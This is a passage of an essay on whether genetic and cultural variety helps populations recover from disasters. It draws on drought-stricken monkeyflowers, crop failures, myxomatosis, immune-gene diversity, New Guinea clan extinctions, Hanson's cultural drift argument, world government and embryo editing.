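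The best recent case is the scarlet monkeyflower, a streamside plant of western North America. In March 2026, UBC's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* described the results as the first demonstration in the wild that plant populations can evolve quickly enough to rebound from extreme drought. The study appeared in *Science* as *Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought*. The 2024 preprint by Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, reports surveys of 19 populations from 2010 to 2018, a period that included California's worst four-year drought in more than 10,000 years. Fifteen populations were on course to decline during the drought. Afterwards, 14 of the 19 were growing on average, while three had died out within the area surveyed.

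Populations recovered faster where drought-associated variants had spread faster, and this explained 46% of the differences in recovery. Diversity across the whole genome before the drought did not predict recovery. Diversity at the genes associated with climate predicted it weakly, explaining 12% of the differences, or 82% once Anstett and colleagues left out three unusual populations. The 12% is the safer figure, because leaving out a few cases that don't fit can make almost any pattern look stronger. The end of the drought could also explain the recovery, but populations that had wetter and cooler weather afterwards did not do better. The study supports the point about heritability on the hillside, that high overall genetic diversity is of little use to a population if it is not in the genes relevant to the threat.

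### One person in 100,000

Suppose a new disease reaches everybody and kills everyone except the carriers of a certain gene variant, who make up one person in 100,000. Among 8 billion people there would be about 80,000 survivors. In an isolated group of 500 people, the chance of finding even one carrier is

1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. The variant is equally common in both populations, but only the large one can count on having it. Two hundred such groups, with 100,000 people between them, would have a 63% chance of including at least one carrier, who might well have no one to start a family with.

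To rebuild, the 80,000 survivors would first have to find one another. A city of ten million would have about a hundred survivors, perhaps a quarter of them women of childbearing age. A town of 50,000 would probably have none. Because the resistance is heritable, survivors would often be close relatives, so fewer people would be alone, but they would also have fewer possible partners. Resistant infants could still die because nobody was left to feed them.

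A few dozen people can be enough to rebuild a population, at least when they have fertile land and no epidemic. In 1790, nine mutineers from the *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island with about eighteen Polynesians. Only one of the men was still alive at the end of 1800, but by 1856 there were more than 190 islanders. At 1% growth a year, 80,000 people would take nearly 1,200 years to reach 8 billion again, and at 2% nearly 600.

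Inbreeding would be a problem mainly for groups that stayed small. Fifty unrelated founders carry about 99% of their population's genetic diversity, measured by how much two copies of a gene differ on average. If the group grows quickly, it keeps most of that diversity, but after twenty generations at fifty people it would have about 82%. Rare variants are much easier to lose. A variant that makes up a thousandth of all copies of a gene has only about a 10% chance of being present among the fifty founders. Survivors could therefore look genetically healthy and still have lost the rare variant they would need to resist the next disease.

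Gyngell (2012), in *Enhancing the Species*, adds that a population reduced by a pandemic is more vulnerable to later disasters, such as an asteroid impact. If all 80,000 survivors gathered in one region, a local disaster could kill them all.

### Crops without variety

Uniform crops show what happens when few or no individuals resist. Powell describes two cases that critics of genetic engineering often use, one of which is the Irish potato famine. In the 1840s, many of the Irish poor lived on a potato called the lumper. Farmers grew it from pieces of older tubers, so the plants were clones, and when blight arrived in 1845 it could infect one field as easily as the next. Powell writes that nearly a quarter of the Irish population died. Historians usually put the deaths at about one million out of some 8.5 million, or one in eight. Powell's figure is closer to the total fall in population,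 which includes emigrants. Uniformity helps to explain why the crop failed, but blight struck potatoes across Europe. Far more people died in Ireland because the poor there had little else to eat and the government gave too little relief.

The second case is California's vineyards. Experts at the University of California, Davis, had recommended a productive rootstock called AxR1. They thought it could resist phylloxera, an insect that had destroyed most of Europe's vineyards in the nineteenth century. In the 1980s, a form of phylloxera that thrived on AxR1 spread through the vines. Powell puts the cost at a billion dollars and the replanted area at 2 million acres. The acreage must be wrong, because California had well under a million acres of vines of all kinds.

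Growers recovered in both cases by using variety from outside the uniform crop. Californians replanted with other rootstocks, bred from wild American vines that had evolved alongside the insect. Potato breeders brought in resistance from a wild Mexican relative, though new strains of blight later overcame most of it. AxR1 had already failed in Europe and South Africa, but the Californians did not learn from those local disasters.

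Both cases are weak analogies for people. Lumper potatoes were genetically almost identical, whereas even a heavily engineered human population would probably still vary at most of its genes. A closer comparison would be a population uniform only in the genes that matter for a particular disease.

### Myxomatosis in rabbits

In 1950, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of infected laboratory rabbits, and by common estimates Australia's rabbit population fell from about 600 million to 100 million within two years.

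The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues then measured how the survivors' descendants changed. After successive outbreaks at Lake Urana in New South Wales, they caught young wild rabbits and infected them with a standard strain that killed 90% of rabbits with no history of the disease. After seven outbreaks, the same strain killed only about a quarter. Within a few years, milder strains of the virus also largely replaced the original, because a rabbit that lives longer gives mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. Rabbit numbers recovered partly because the rabbits had become more resistant and partly because the disease had become less deadly.

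In 2019, Joel Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of rabbits from before and after the epidemics in Australia, Britain and France. Many of the same variants had become more common in all three countries, which means that most of the resistance came from variants that rabbits already carried. Resistance depended on many genes with small effects. This may be why Australia's rabbits still carried resistance variants, although most descend from a couple of dozen animals that a settler imported in 1859. A founding group that small would probably have lost a single variant as rare as one in 100,000. In theory, a population can recover through changes in many genes or in one, and the size of the environmental change affects which happens, according to the 2026 paper *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue*.

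By the 1990s the virus had evolved new ways to suppress the rabbits' immune systems, so the recovery did not end the threat. No human society would accept a recovery like this one. Rabbits can breed within months of birth, so they went through seven generations in a few years. Seven human generations would take about two centuries, and most people born in the early ones would die of the disease.

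### The genes that matter most for disease

For resistance to infectious disease, genetic variety matters most in the genes of the major histocompatibility complex, or MHC. These genes encode molecules that display fragments of a virus or bacterium on the surface of a cell, where immune cells can detect them. Each version of the molecule holds some fragments well and others badly, so a person with two different versions of an MHC gene can usually display a wider range of fragments than someone with two identical copies. In a varied population, a virus that escapes detection in one person may be detected in another.

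Powell notes that the MHC is the most diverse gene cluster of its kind in vertebrates. Geneticists have catalogued more than 40,000 versions of the human MHC genes, though most are very rare. One explanation for this diversity is that viruses evolve to escape the common versions, which gives an advantage to people with unusual ones.

Powell concludes that engineering could make people more alike in many ways without making them more vulnerable to disease, as long as it left enough variety in the immune genes. He proposes deliberately preserving that variety. Gyngell accepts this but points out that doing so may mean restricting what parents can choose. Each parent would want the immune genes that protect best against today's diseases, and if all of them got those genes, the next generation would share the same weaknesses.

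His example is a variant, outside the MHC, that changes a receptor on certain white blood cells and protects people against HIV. He suggested that it might make them more vulnerable to some other virus. People with two copies are indeed more likely to fall seriously ill if they catch West Nile virus. If all parents in a region chose the variant for their children, which is uncertain, the region would be safer from HIV but less safe from West Nile.

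### How varied humans are

*Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* (Kornienko, 2025) reports that two people differ at about 3 million positions in their DNA, or one in every thousand. It describes humans as one of the least genetically diverse species, and links this to their recent origin and to bottlenecks, periods when the population was very small. Most of the variation is between people of the same population, so if a disaster spared only one continent, the survivors would still carry most of the common variants. Many rare variants that occur only elsewhere would be lost. African populations are the most diverse, so the species would lose the most variation if they died out.

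Some proposed bottlenecks are better supported than others. Geneticists broadly agree that the ancestors of people outside Africa went through a bottleneck when they left the continent, some 50,000 to 70,000 years ago. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues proposed a far more severe one. They inferred from 3,154 present-day genomes that human ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song replied in 2025 that the result was probably a statistical artefact, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula also found the evidence insufficient. An older theory holds that the Toba eruption nearly wiped humans out about 74,000 years ago, but archaeologists have found that people on the South African coast lived through that period without any visible setback.

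Even a proven bottleneck would be little evidence of how safe a small population is, because a species can study its own history only if it survived, and any human-like populations that shrank and died out are missing from the count.

### Powell's case for medicine

Powell's most important objection is that people no longer depend on selection. He writes that selection may overcome almost any epidemic in the end, but that its victory "will always be a pyrrhic one". Medieval Europeans had to wait until resistance spread through the population, while modern societies can quarantine the sick, clean the water, teach people how to avoid infection and vaccinate. Powell argues that these responses work faster than selection, save far more lives, and don't depend on genetic diversity.

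A vaccine can protect a population much sooner than natural selection can. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a tested vaccine that December. A human generation lasts nearly thirty times as long as those eleven months. Natural selection also requires more deaths, as the breeder's equation implies. It works only through differences in who survives and has children, so a lethal disease can raise resistance quickly only by killing many of those who lack it, whereas a vaccine can protect people whatever genes they carry.

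Powell also expects genetic engineering to speed up the response by giving people resistant genes without waiting for inheritance, but this is less convincing. Kornienko explains that editing someone who is already born changes only some of their cells. Heritable edits reach only newborns, which is too late to protect adults during an epidemic.

He also separates medicine from variety too sharply, because resistant people help doctors find treatments. Researchers discovered that some people who had repeatedly been exposed to HIV stayed uninfected because they lacked a working version of the receptor in Gyngell's example. Drug companies then looked for a compound that would block the receptor, and regulators approved one, maraviroc, in 2007. Without these people, researchers would have found it harder to learn that humans can live without the receptor.

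### When medicine has failed too

Powell's argument assumes that laboratories, factories and health services keep working. A disease alone can disable them. The World Bank estimated that Ebola had killed about 8% of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives by May 2015, in an epidemic that killed roughly one in a thousand of the country's people. A much deadlier disease could destroy a health service before it had produced anything useful. Gyngell raises the possibility of a pathogen engineered to defeat drugs, vaccines and sanitation. A nuclear war or a long power failure could also leave survivors to face ordinary diseases without modern medicine.

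Some of Powell's measures would still be possible after such a collapse. Villagers can isolate the sick, boil water, wash their hands and bury the dead promptly, as long as someone remembers why these things help. These measures do a lot against cholera, but they mostly just delay infection when a disease spreads through the air before symptoms appear, and delay helps less when nobody is making a vaccine. Isolation can protect a village, as it protected American Samoa, but only while it lasts.

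In these conditions, survival would depend much more on who happened to be resistant. Gyngell argues for keeping standing variation in the immune genes because scientists usually can't predict which genotypes will resist a new disease. The case for doing so is stronger if medicine may fail, since a society without laboratories couldn't engineer resistance even if it knew which genes to use, and would have to rely on the genetic variety already present in living people.

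So Powell is right about most epidemics, and selection is at best a last resort. It would decide the outcome only if a disaster was too severe for medicine to stop but mild enough for resistant people to survive. Nobody knows how likely that is, but the cases in which medicine works are poor evidence about it, because a catastrophe that threatened the whole species would probably be one in which medicine had failed.

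### When nobody resists

Genetic variety does not protect a population if no variant can survive the threat. Around 1900, the forests of eastern North America held some 4 billion American chestnut trees, which were genetically varied and spread over a vast area. A fungus from Asia, which botanists first noticed in New York in 1904, killed nearly all of them within fifty years. Many old roots still send up shoots, but the fungus usually kills them before they mature, and foresters have found only a few trees with even modest resistance. The variation that the American trees needed existed only in other species, such as the Chinese chestnut, which resists the fungus well because the two evolved together.

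Mirror bacteria might pose a similar problem for humans. They are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that such bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of humans, other animals and plants, and could cause lethal infections in many species at once. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away. In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss how to prevent anyone from creating them and which related research should stop.

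The warning is an inference, since no mirror bacterium exists to test, and the real danger could be smaller. If the warning is right, the 40,000 versions of the MHC genes would help little, because they are all variations on one molecular system that evolved to detect ordinary microbes. There might be no resistant people in a population of 8 billion, just as in one of 500. In that case h² would be zero however much people varied in other ways, and a population of clones would face almost the same risk as today's population. People would have to prevent such organisms from being made, or find a defence that nobody was born with.

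## How societies recover by selection

People can learn defences from one another that nobody was born with. A village that drinks from the river may start boiling its water after seeing that a neighbouring village that boils its water stays healthy. Anthropologists call the wider process cultural group selection, in which groups differ in their customs and institutions, and some customs spread because the groups that have them do better.

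Recovery by selection works only if groups stay different even though people trade, marry and move between them. These differences last because children mostly copy what is common around them and adults punish those who break local rules. Institutions are also hard for other groups to copy, because the members of a court or an irrigation council know many things about running it that they couldn't fully explain to a visitor.

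### Four ways for a custom to spread

In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues list four forces that act on cultural groups, with very different consequences for the people whose customs are replaced.

| Force | How the custom spreads | What happens to people who lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Groups without it collapse or lose wars, and others take their land | Some die, and the rest scatter or join the winners |
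| Imitation | Other groups copy it | They keep their land and many of their other customs |
| Migration | People move to groups that have it | They leave home and take up new customs |
| Fertility | Groups that have it raise more children | They live out their lives but become a smaller share of humanity |

Imitation can be quick. After 1868, Japan's new rulers sent officials abroad to study Western institutions, and by 1889 the country had a constitution that drew heavily on Prussia's. But people can copy only what they notice. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with gangs, groups of fishers who share a harbour. If one gang fits its boats with radios, its neighbours can see the antennas and do the same. If a gang succeeds because it keeps good accounts, outsiders may never find out, and the habit will spread only if gangs without it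 tend to fail. The same must be true of any custom whose benefits take generations to appear.

Zhang and Mace (2021) point out in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* that a culture can therefore end without anybody dying. They use ancient DNA to distinguish cases where a people was replaced from cases where it adopted a new culture. In Malawi, incoming farmers almost entirely replaced the earlier foragers. In Latvia and Ukraine, foragers seem to have taken up Neolithic ways of life, since their remains show no ancestry from the farmers who spread out of Anatolia. War often leads to a mixture of the two. The survivors of a defeated group, they add, may quickly join the winners and then adopt their identity through marriage or under compulsion.

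Imitators rarely copy everything. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) raise this as a problem for the theory, because a group's success doesn't explain why others copy one of its customs and not the rest. Selective copying is mostly good for recovery. The hungry farmers can start resting their fields and keep their own language and gods, so the valley recovers and loses little variety. But they may also copy a custom that doesn't help, such as their neighbours' harvest festival.

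The four forces can pull in opposite directions. Many cities in medieval Europe recorded more deaths than births and grew only because people kept moving in, so migration favoured city life while fertility and survival worked against it.

### Clan extinction in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Soltis, Boyd and Richerson made the best-known attempt to measure how often groups fail. They collected anthropologists' records of clans in New Guinea, where small farming groups fought one another frequently. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that among the Mae Enga, one of their strongest cases, 18% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples in the study, the figure ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Zhang and Mace cite the same study for a rate of 10%.

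A clan usually disappeared after losing a war to a neighbour. Most of its members survived, because they could go to live with relatives in other clans nearby.

A simple model shows how fast such failures could spread a useful custom. Suppose clans with the custom never fail, a fraction e of the clans without it fail each generation, and the surviving clans divide and fill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. If p is the share of clans with the custom, the odds p / (1 − p) grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − e) each generation.

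| Clans failing per generation | Years for the custom to go from 1% to 50% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 7,100 |
| 10% | 1,100 |
| 16.7% | 630 |
| 31.3% | 310 |

These are best cases, because few customs protect a clan completely. A custom that only halved the median risk would take about 1,200 years. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a custom would need about 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

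Farmers with exhausted soil can't wait that long. If past societies recovered within a lifetime or two, they probably did so mostly through imitation and migration.

Turchin adds that the clans which failed were very small groups within much larger ones. Peoples who shared a language hardly ever disappeared, which is why New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. He attributes their survival to the mountains and forests, which kept wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, one people after another spread across thousands of kilometres and displaced other languages. In New Guinea, then, selection could act on whatever differed between neighbouring clans, but hardly at all on customs that a whole people shared.

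Others doubt how much group selection explains even where groups compete. Ross and Atkinson (2016) argue that customs often change gradually from place to place, so apparent groups may have no real boundaries for selection to act on. Singh, Glowacki and Wrangham (2016) think that self-interested people may create rules by bargaining and coercion, without contests between groups. If they are right, a society can sometimes repair its institutions from within and depends less on having different neighbours.

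### Why earlier collapses were survivable

States, though much larger than clans, have also failed often. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk examines the history of more than 300 of them. He uses "Goliath" to mean a large society built on hierarchies in which a few people dominate the rest. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he blames most collapses on oligarchy and contrasts Goliaths with hunter-gatherer groups, which could split up and rejoin as conditions changed.

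Most people could often survive the fall of a Goliath. In August 2025 Kemp told the *Guardian* that people grew taller and healthier after the fall of Rome. They had not relied on the empire for much and could keep farming without it. His modern example is Somalia, where local orders replaced the central state after it failed, according to New Space Economy's review (2025).

Bones are reasonable evidence about the people who survived a collapse or were born after it, but they make the collapse itself look less harmful than it was. If a third of a population dies, the survivors have more land each and may well grow taller. Written records are even less complete. According to Peace Magazine's review of *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp himself cautions that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from them.

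Kemp expects the next collapse to be worse. Today's countries form "a single, global Goliath", according to the publisher's summary on BookBrowse, and Penguin's description (2025) says its fall would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". Kemp gave the *Guardian* several reasons. Rulers fighting to keep power once had swords or muskets, but some now have nuclear weapons. Most people today do specialised work and couldn't feed themselves if supply chains failed. The shocks are also larger, since past climate changes were mostly regional and mild compared with today's warming.

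A further reason, summarised by New Space Economy, is that efficient modern systems fail together. A bank failure or a shortage of parts can spread through the world economy faster than any shock past societies faced. Because of this common-cause failure, places that would once have taken in refugees or sold grain might be in trouble at the same time.

But connections between regions also save lives. In 1922 an American relief organisation was feeding about ten million people a day in famine-stricken Soviet Russia, which would have been impossible in a world of isolated regions. Global trade makes local hunger less deadly, but it also makes worldwide hunger more likely. Kemp's history is good evidence about local disasters, but no worldwide collapse has ever happened, so his forecast relies more on reasoning about modern weapons and supply chains than on his 300 cases.

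### Hanson's premises

Hanson's argument about cultural drift, which doesn't require a sudden collapse, starts by distinguishing customs that individuals can vary from customs that only a whole society can change. Anyone can try a new recipe, but every country except Iran forbids paying kidney donors. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he compares shared customs of this kind to the features that all members of a species must have in common to breed. Selection can improve shared customs only by favouring some societies over others.

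Hanson pictures each culture as a point, and the ways of life that currently work as a region that moves when conditions change. If some cultures are already where the region is going and can multiply there, no single culture has to follow it. Whether this succeeds depends on four things, all of which he thinks have worsened since 1700.

His first premise is that cultural variety has fallen. Governments merged peasant cultures of about a thousand people each into a couple of hundred nations by imposing shared languages, schools and laws. He says the world's elites have also merged into a single culture during the last century. He regards the surviving differences in food and holidays as shallow because they hardly affect who has children or which societies last. When pressed on the numbers, he allows that as many as ten deep cultures may be left.

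The number of cultures is an impression, and the argument is sensitive to it. If each culture has a 1% chance of being suited to some new condition, independently of the others, then with 100,000 cultures at least one is virtually certain to be suited to it. The chance is still 87% with 200 cultures, but below 10% with ten. On these assumptions, the merging of villages into nations did much less damage than the merging of nations into one elite culture would do, but the second merger is harder to demonstrate.

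Hanson's second premise is that selection has also weakened. In 1700 a village with a harmful custom was so close to starvation that its neighbours would soon absorb it, whereas rich, peaceful countries can keep such a custom for generations. His most recent example of a war destroying a major culture is the defeat of Austria-Hungary in the First World War. Differences in fertility still select between cultures, but slowly.

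Conditions also change faster than they used to. Hanson estimates that the world economy once doubled about every thousand years and now doubles in less than twenty, so cultures must adapt around fifty times as fast. The New Guinea figures partly support this contrast. If a custom takes 600 years to spread through the failure of groups, such selection could barely keep up with the old rate of change and is far too slow for the new one. The figures also suggest that Hanson overestimates how well selection worked in the past, since even in New Guinea, customs common to a whole people were under very little selection.

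Hanson's remaining premise is that cultures now change themselves more. Peasants tried to live as their parents had, whereas from about 1900 artists, students and political activists set out to change their societies. In surveys he has run, the young won at least three-quarters of cultural conflicts with the old. He thinks the young are mostly guided by concerns other than whether their societies will last, so the changes they push for affect survival almost at random.

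Hanson concludes from these premises that shared norms have probably long been moving away from what works. His main evidence is falling fertility, but in *Our Big Oops* he also lists mental illness, drug addiction, legal complexity and overspending on education and medicine.

### The future he expects

Hanson's best guess is that civilization will decline somewhat as Rome did. Population will peak and fall, then the economy will shrink and innovation will slow almost to a halt. He argues that societies became liberal partly to keep up with innovative rivals, so they will become less liberal once there is little innovation. Meanwhile, he expects insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) to keep growing until they become dominant.

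In a 2024 talk quoted in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson called this outcome "pretty bad" but "not existential". In the more recent interview he again says that he doesn't see extinction as the main risk. He fears that humanity would lose open inquiry, democracy and equality between the sexes, at least for a long while. He also expects the heirs to grow rich, form their own monoculture and decline in turn, until somebody finds a way to stop the cycle.

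The timing is roughly right if growth continues. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double every twenty years. At that rate there would be around 410 million in two centuries and more than 8 billion in just under three centuries. But fifteen doublings in a row is a lot to assume. As their numbers grew, the Amish would run out of cheap farmland, and they now depend on hospitals, factories and courts that other people run. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* adds that the Amish would change as their population grew, and that liberal branches might split off and become the majority.

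Hanson compares the Amish to the early Christians, who also doubled about every twenty years for three centuries. But the Christians grew largely by converting other Romans, whereas the Amish grow almost entirely by having children. Converts brought Latin, Roman law and much Greek philosophy into the new culture. A takeover by births alone could preserve far less of the old culture, so Hanson's fear of losing it is better founded than his own comparison suggests.

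### Objections to the drift argument

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* mainly objects that if the Amish replace the majority, selection has worked as it should, so it is odd to call this a failure of humanity's adaptive process. It also says that Hanson asks readers to look at their culture from outside, yet everything he fears losing is something that people inside it value. Hanson replied that this was the point, because Romans who loved their culture had reason to prevent its fall, and an outside view shows people that theirs is in danger.

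That reply saves the argument but narrows it to a warning for people who like liberal, inquiring societies, which the Amish have no reason to heed. According to another, more general reply in the same discussion, the fall of the dominant culture would harm people nearly everywhere because that culture is now worldwide. Selection can bring recovery in the long run and still be terrible for those who live through it, as it was for Australia's rabbits during myxomatosis.

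The word "maladaptive" can also mislead, because in biology it describes a trait that leaves its bearers with fewer descendants, which does not make the trait bad. A couple who have one child and a happy life have not made a mistake by their own standards. Hanson answers that lineages that don't last can't achieve anything in the long run. That gives anyone with long-term aims a good reason to care about survival, but it doesn't justify listing overspending on medicine alongside low fertility. To call such spending maladaptive, he would need evidence that it makes societies shrink or fail.

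Hanson's interviewer raises a related puzzle in a later essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. People who want to protect their favourite parts of a culture from natural selection seem to be doing what Hanson says is killing it. The interviewer suspects circular reasoning but can't quite locate it. One way to resolve the puzzle is to treat survival as a constraint, so that people can keep what they value as long as the culture as a whole, including its birth rate, can last.

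Another problem is that geneticists use "drift" for random change, but the fall in fertility in country after country has a direction. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson uses the word for any change that selection isn't correcting. This can be a random walk or a predictable slide, such as a return to the habits of foragers once the pressures that produced farming societies have relaxed.

Even on that definition, selection has probably not stopped. If people admire and copy those with long educations and successful careers, and such people have few children, then small families will spread by imitation even though people with small families leave fewer descendants. Selection among ideas is then as strong as ever, but it favors ideas that attract followers over those that lead people to have more children. The remedy would be to change what people admire, and having more cultures would help only if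 people in some of them admired something else.

Another reason fertility is a weaker test of the theory than Hanson suggests is that contraception, city life and long schooling would reduce births in many countries even if their cultures remained completely separate. In France, births began to fall in the eighteenth century, when, by Hanson's account, the country still had many distinct peasant cultures. A shared elite culture may have sped up the later decline, but it can't explain why births began to fall.

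*Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds the forecast of failing innovation the weakest part of Hanson's argument. Hanson relies on growth models in which a shrinking population produces fewer ideas. The economist Charles Jones, whose model he cites, wrote that his own results "are not a forecast". The anthropologist Robert Boyd, a co-author of the New Guinea study, thinks universities and laboratories have made progress less dependent on population size, and says he would worry more if humanity fell to 100,000 people. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy innovating, but doubts it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks are left. His interviewer considers this too pessimistic.

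The premises about weaker selection and faster change remain fairly plausible despite these objections. The inference from them to a worldwide decline is much less secure, because it assumes that low fertility will persist for centuries and that nobody will find a remedy, even though every government can already see the problem in its statistics.

### Variety, invention and coordination

If too little variety is the problem, people could try to create more. Hanson considers dividing the world into many insular groups with deep differences, but thinks this would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. His interviewer goes through milder proposals and finds an obstacle to each. Children from a small experimental community usually join the majority unless the community is very insular, and most people dislike insular communities and call them cults.

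Inventions often come from combining ideas that nobody had put together before, so a society in which people know different things has more ideas to combine. But the same differences make it harder for people to understand one another and agree on goals. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this the paradox of diversity.

In the model, a group of people must between them master M fields of knowledge, and each person has a learning capacity of b. When everyone specialises in one field, each person reaches a skill of b but shares no knowledge with specialists in other fields. If they all learn every field instead, they understand one another perfectly but reach a skill of only b/M in each, which is a tenth of the specialist's skill when there are ten fields. Larger groups can support more specialists, which is why New York has doctors who treat one part of the kidney while a small town has a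 general doctor.

The evidence they review is mixed, as the paradox would suggest. Countries whose residents were born in many different places tend to have faster economic growth, while countries with more ethnic and linguistic diversity tend to have slower growth. In a forecasting contest, diversity improved the performance of large teams and harmed that of small ones. A study of firms in 18 industries found that those with strong, uniform cultures did well in stable markets but did worse than more varied firms in volatile markets. Most of these findings are correlations, and they measure diversity in different ways.

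The study of firms bears most directly on recovery. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call a society's ability to adapt when circumstances change "cultural evolvability", and argue that it always involves some loss of efficiency in the present. A society with many ways of doing things will have some that are worse than today's best. Getting rid of these makes the society more efficient now but leaves it fewer alternatives later. Gyngell made much the same point about parents and immune genes.

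How the differences are distributed also matters. The same total variety can be spread through every town in a country or concentrated in separate communities. Concentration keeps whole ways of life going as working examples, which the hungry farmers needed. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report that moderate diversity clustered in this way is associated with more conflict, especially when resources are scarce, so the kind of variety most useful for recovery may also carry the greatest risk of conflict.

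### A world with one government

A world government would be the fullest form of coordination between countries. It could end wars between states and decide matters that no country can settle alone, such as how much carbon each may emit. These gains might be enormous, since the Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people and a nuclear war could kill far more.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would remove an outside check on bad rulers. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union lasted longer, but its citizens and eventually its leaders could see that people in the West lived better. Nearly three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, until the government built a wall to keep them in. Each of these checks requires another country, so nobody could invade a totalitarian world government, flee from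 it or compare it with anything else.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. These are untestable guesses, useful mainly for showing how much he thinks rival countries matter. By his estimates, losing them would make lasting tyranny 250 times as likely.

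Even a government that isn't tyrannical can make a lasting mistake if it has no rivals. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond compares China and Europe in the fifteenth century. The Chinese court stopped sending out its treasure fleets in the 1430s, and there was no rival court to continue the voyages. When the king of Portugal rejected Columbus's plan, Columbus took it to Spain. But competition between states spreads whatever makes a state powerful, whether or not it is good for anyone else, and what followed Columbus's voyage was catastrophic for the peoples of the Americas.

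The gains in peace from merging states are also less certain than they look. China had one government when the Taiping Rebellion began in 1850, and at least 20 million people died in that war. Merging states removes wars between them, but people still have reasons to fight over who controls the merged state, and they have more to gain by winning.

A federation could keep some of the benefits of rivalry by letting its regions run different schools, courts and economies. People could then leave regions with bad policies, and regions could copy good policies from each other. This works only while the central government tolerates the differences, and it has less to lose by abolishing them if it has no rivals. Separate states can also coordinate on particular dangers without merging. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox while each had thousands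 of nuclear weapons aimed at the other.

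## Whether genetic engineering would make people more alike

Genes normally spread far more slowly than customs, but heritable genetic engineering could make them spread faster. Whether this made people more alike would depend on how much of the genome clinics changed and whether parents around the world wanted the same changes.

### How much each method changes

Parents who use embryo selection create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), have the embryos' DNA tested and choose one. The child still has an ordinary mixture of its parents' genes. Gene editing alters the DNA itself, and cloning gives a child the whole genome of one existing person.

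| Method | What it changes | Positions altered in one child |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Which of a couple's embryos becomes a child | None |
| Editing a few sites | Variants with a large effect, such as those behind a single-gene disease | 1 to about 10 |
| Editing many sites | Variants that each affect a trait slightly | Tens to hundreds |
| Cloning | The whole genome | Millions, compared with an ordinary child |

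*Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) argues that editing tens or hundreds of variants in one embryo could become technically possible within about thirty years. Even that many edits would leave nearly all of the genome unchanged. Two unrelated people differ at about 3 million positions, and if clinics made the same 300 edits in every child on Earth, two unrelated children would still differ at about 99.99% of those positions.

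Embryo selection has much weaker effects than editing on traits that depend on many genes. Visscher and colleagues cite a calculation that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift such a trait by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a trait varies (about 7 centimetres for men's height). For a single influential variant, though, selection works nearly as well as editing. One version of the APOE gene greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Visscher and colleagues estimate that replacing it with a protective version would cut the lifetime risk from 5% to 2.9%, while selecting embryos without it would cut the risk to 3.2%.

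Powell argues that screening embryos could never produce anything like a monoculture, because mutation and the reshuffling of genes in each generation would continue. That is right about the genome as a whole, but clinics could get rid of a single rare variant almost as quickly by selecting embryos as by editing them. A person with a rare variant usually has only one copy, so about half of a couple's embryos will lack it.

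Cloning would reduce variety most if many parents copied the same few people. Powell points out that if everyone alive cloned themselves once, the next generation would be just as diverse as this one. He presumes that it would also be no more vulnerable to disease, but his own account of why sex evolved gives a reason to doubt this. According to one leading theory, sex evolved because parasites adapt to common combinations of genes, and reshuffling keeps producing new ones. People who cloned themselves for many generations would stop producing new combinations while their parasites kept adapting.

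### What clinics do and what the law allows

Some companies already sell embryo selection based on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants on a disease or trait. The first child whose parents used such a score was born in 2020. Genome editing has produced at least two children, twins whose birth the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018. He had edited the receptor in Gyngell's example to try to make them immune to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

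According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, in 2025 three startups (Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive) were considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and one of its founders has since started another company, Origin Genomics. A serious technical problem with embryo editing is that a tool injected into an egg may change some of the embryo's cells and not others. Clinicians can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure that the remaining cells have the right DNA.

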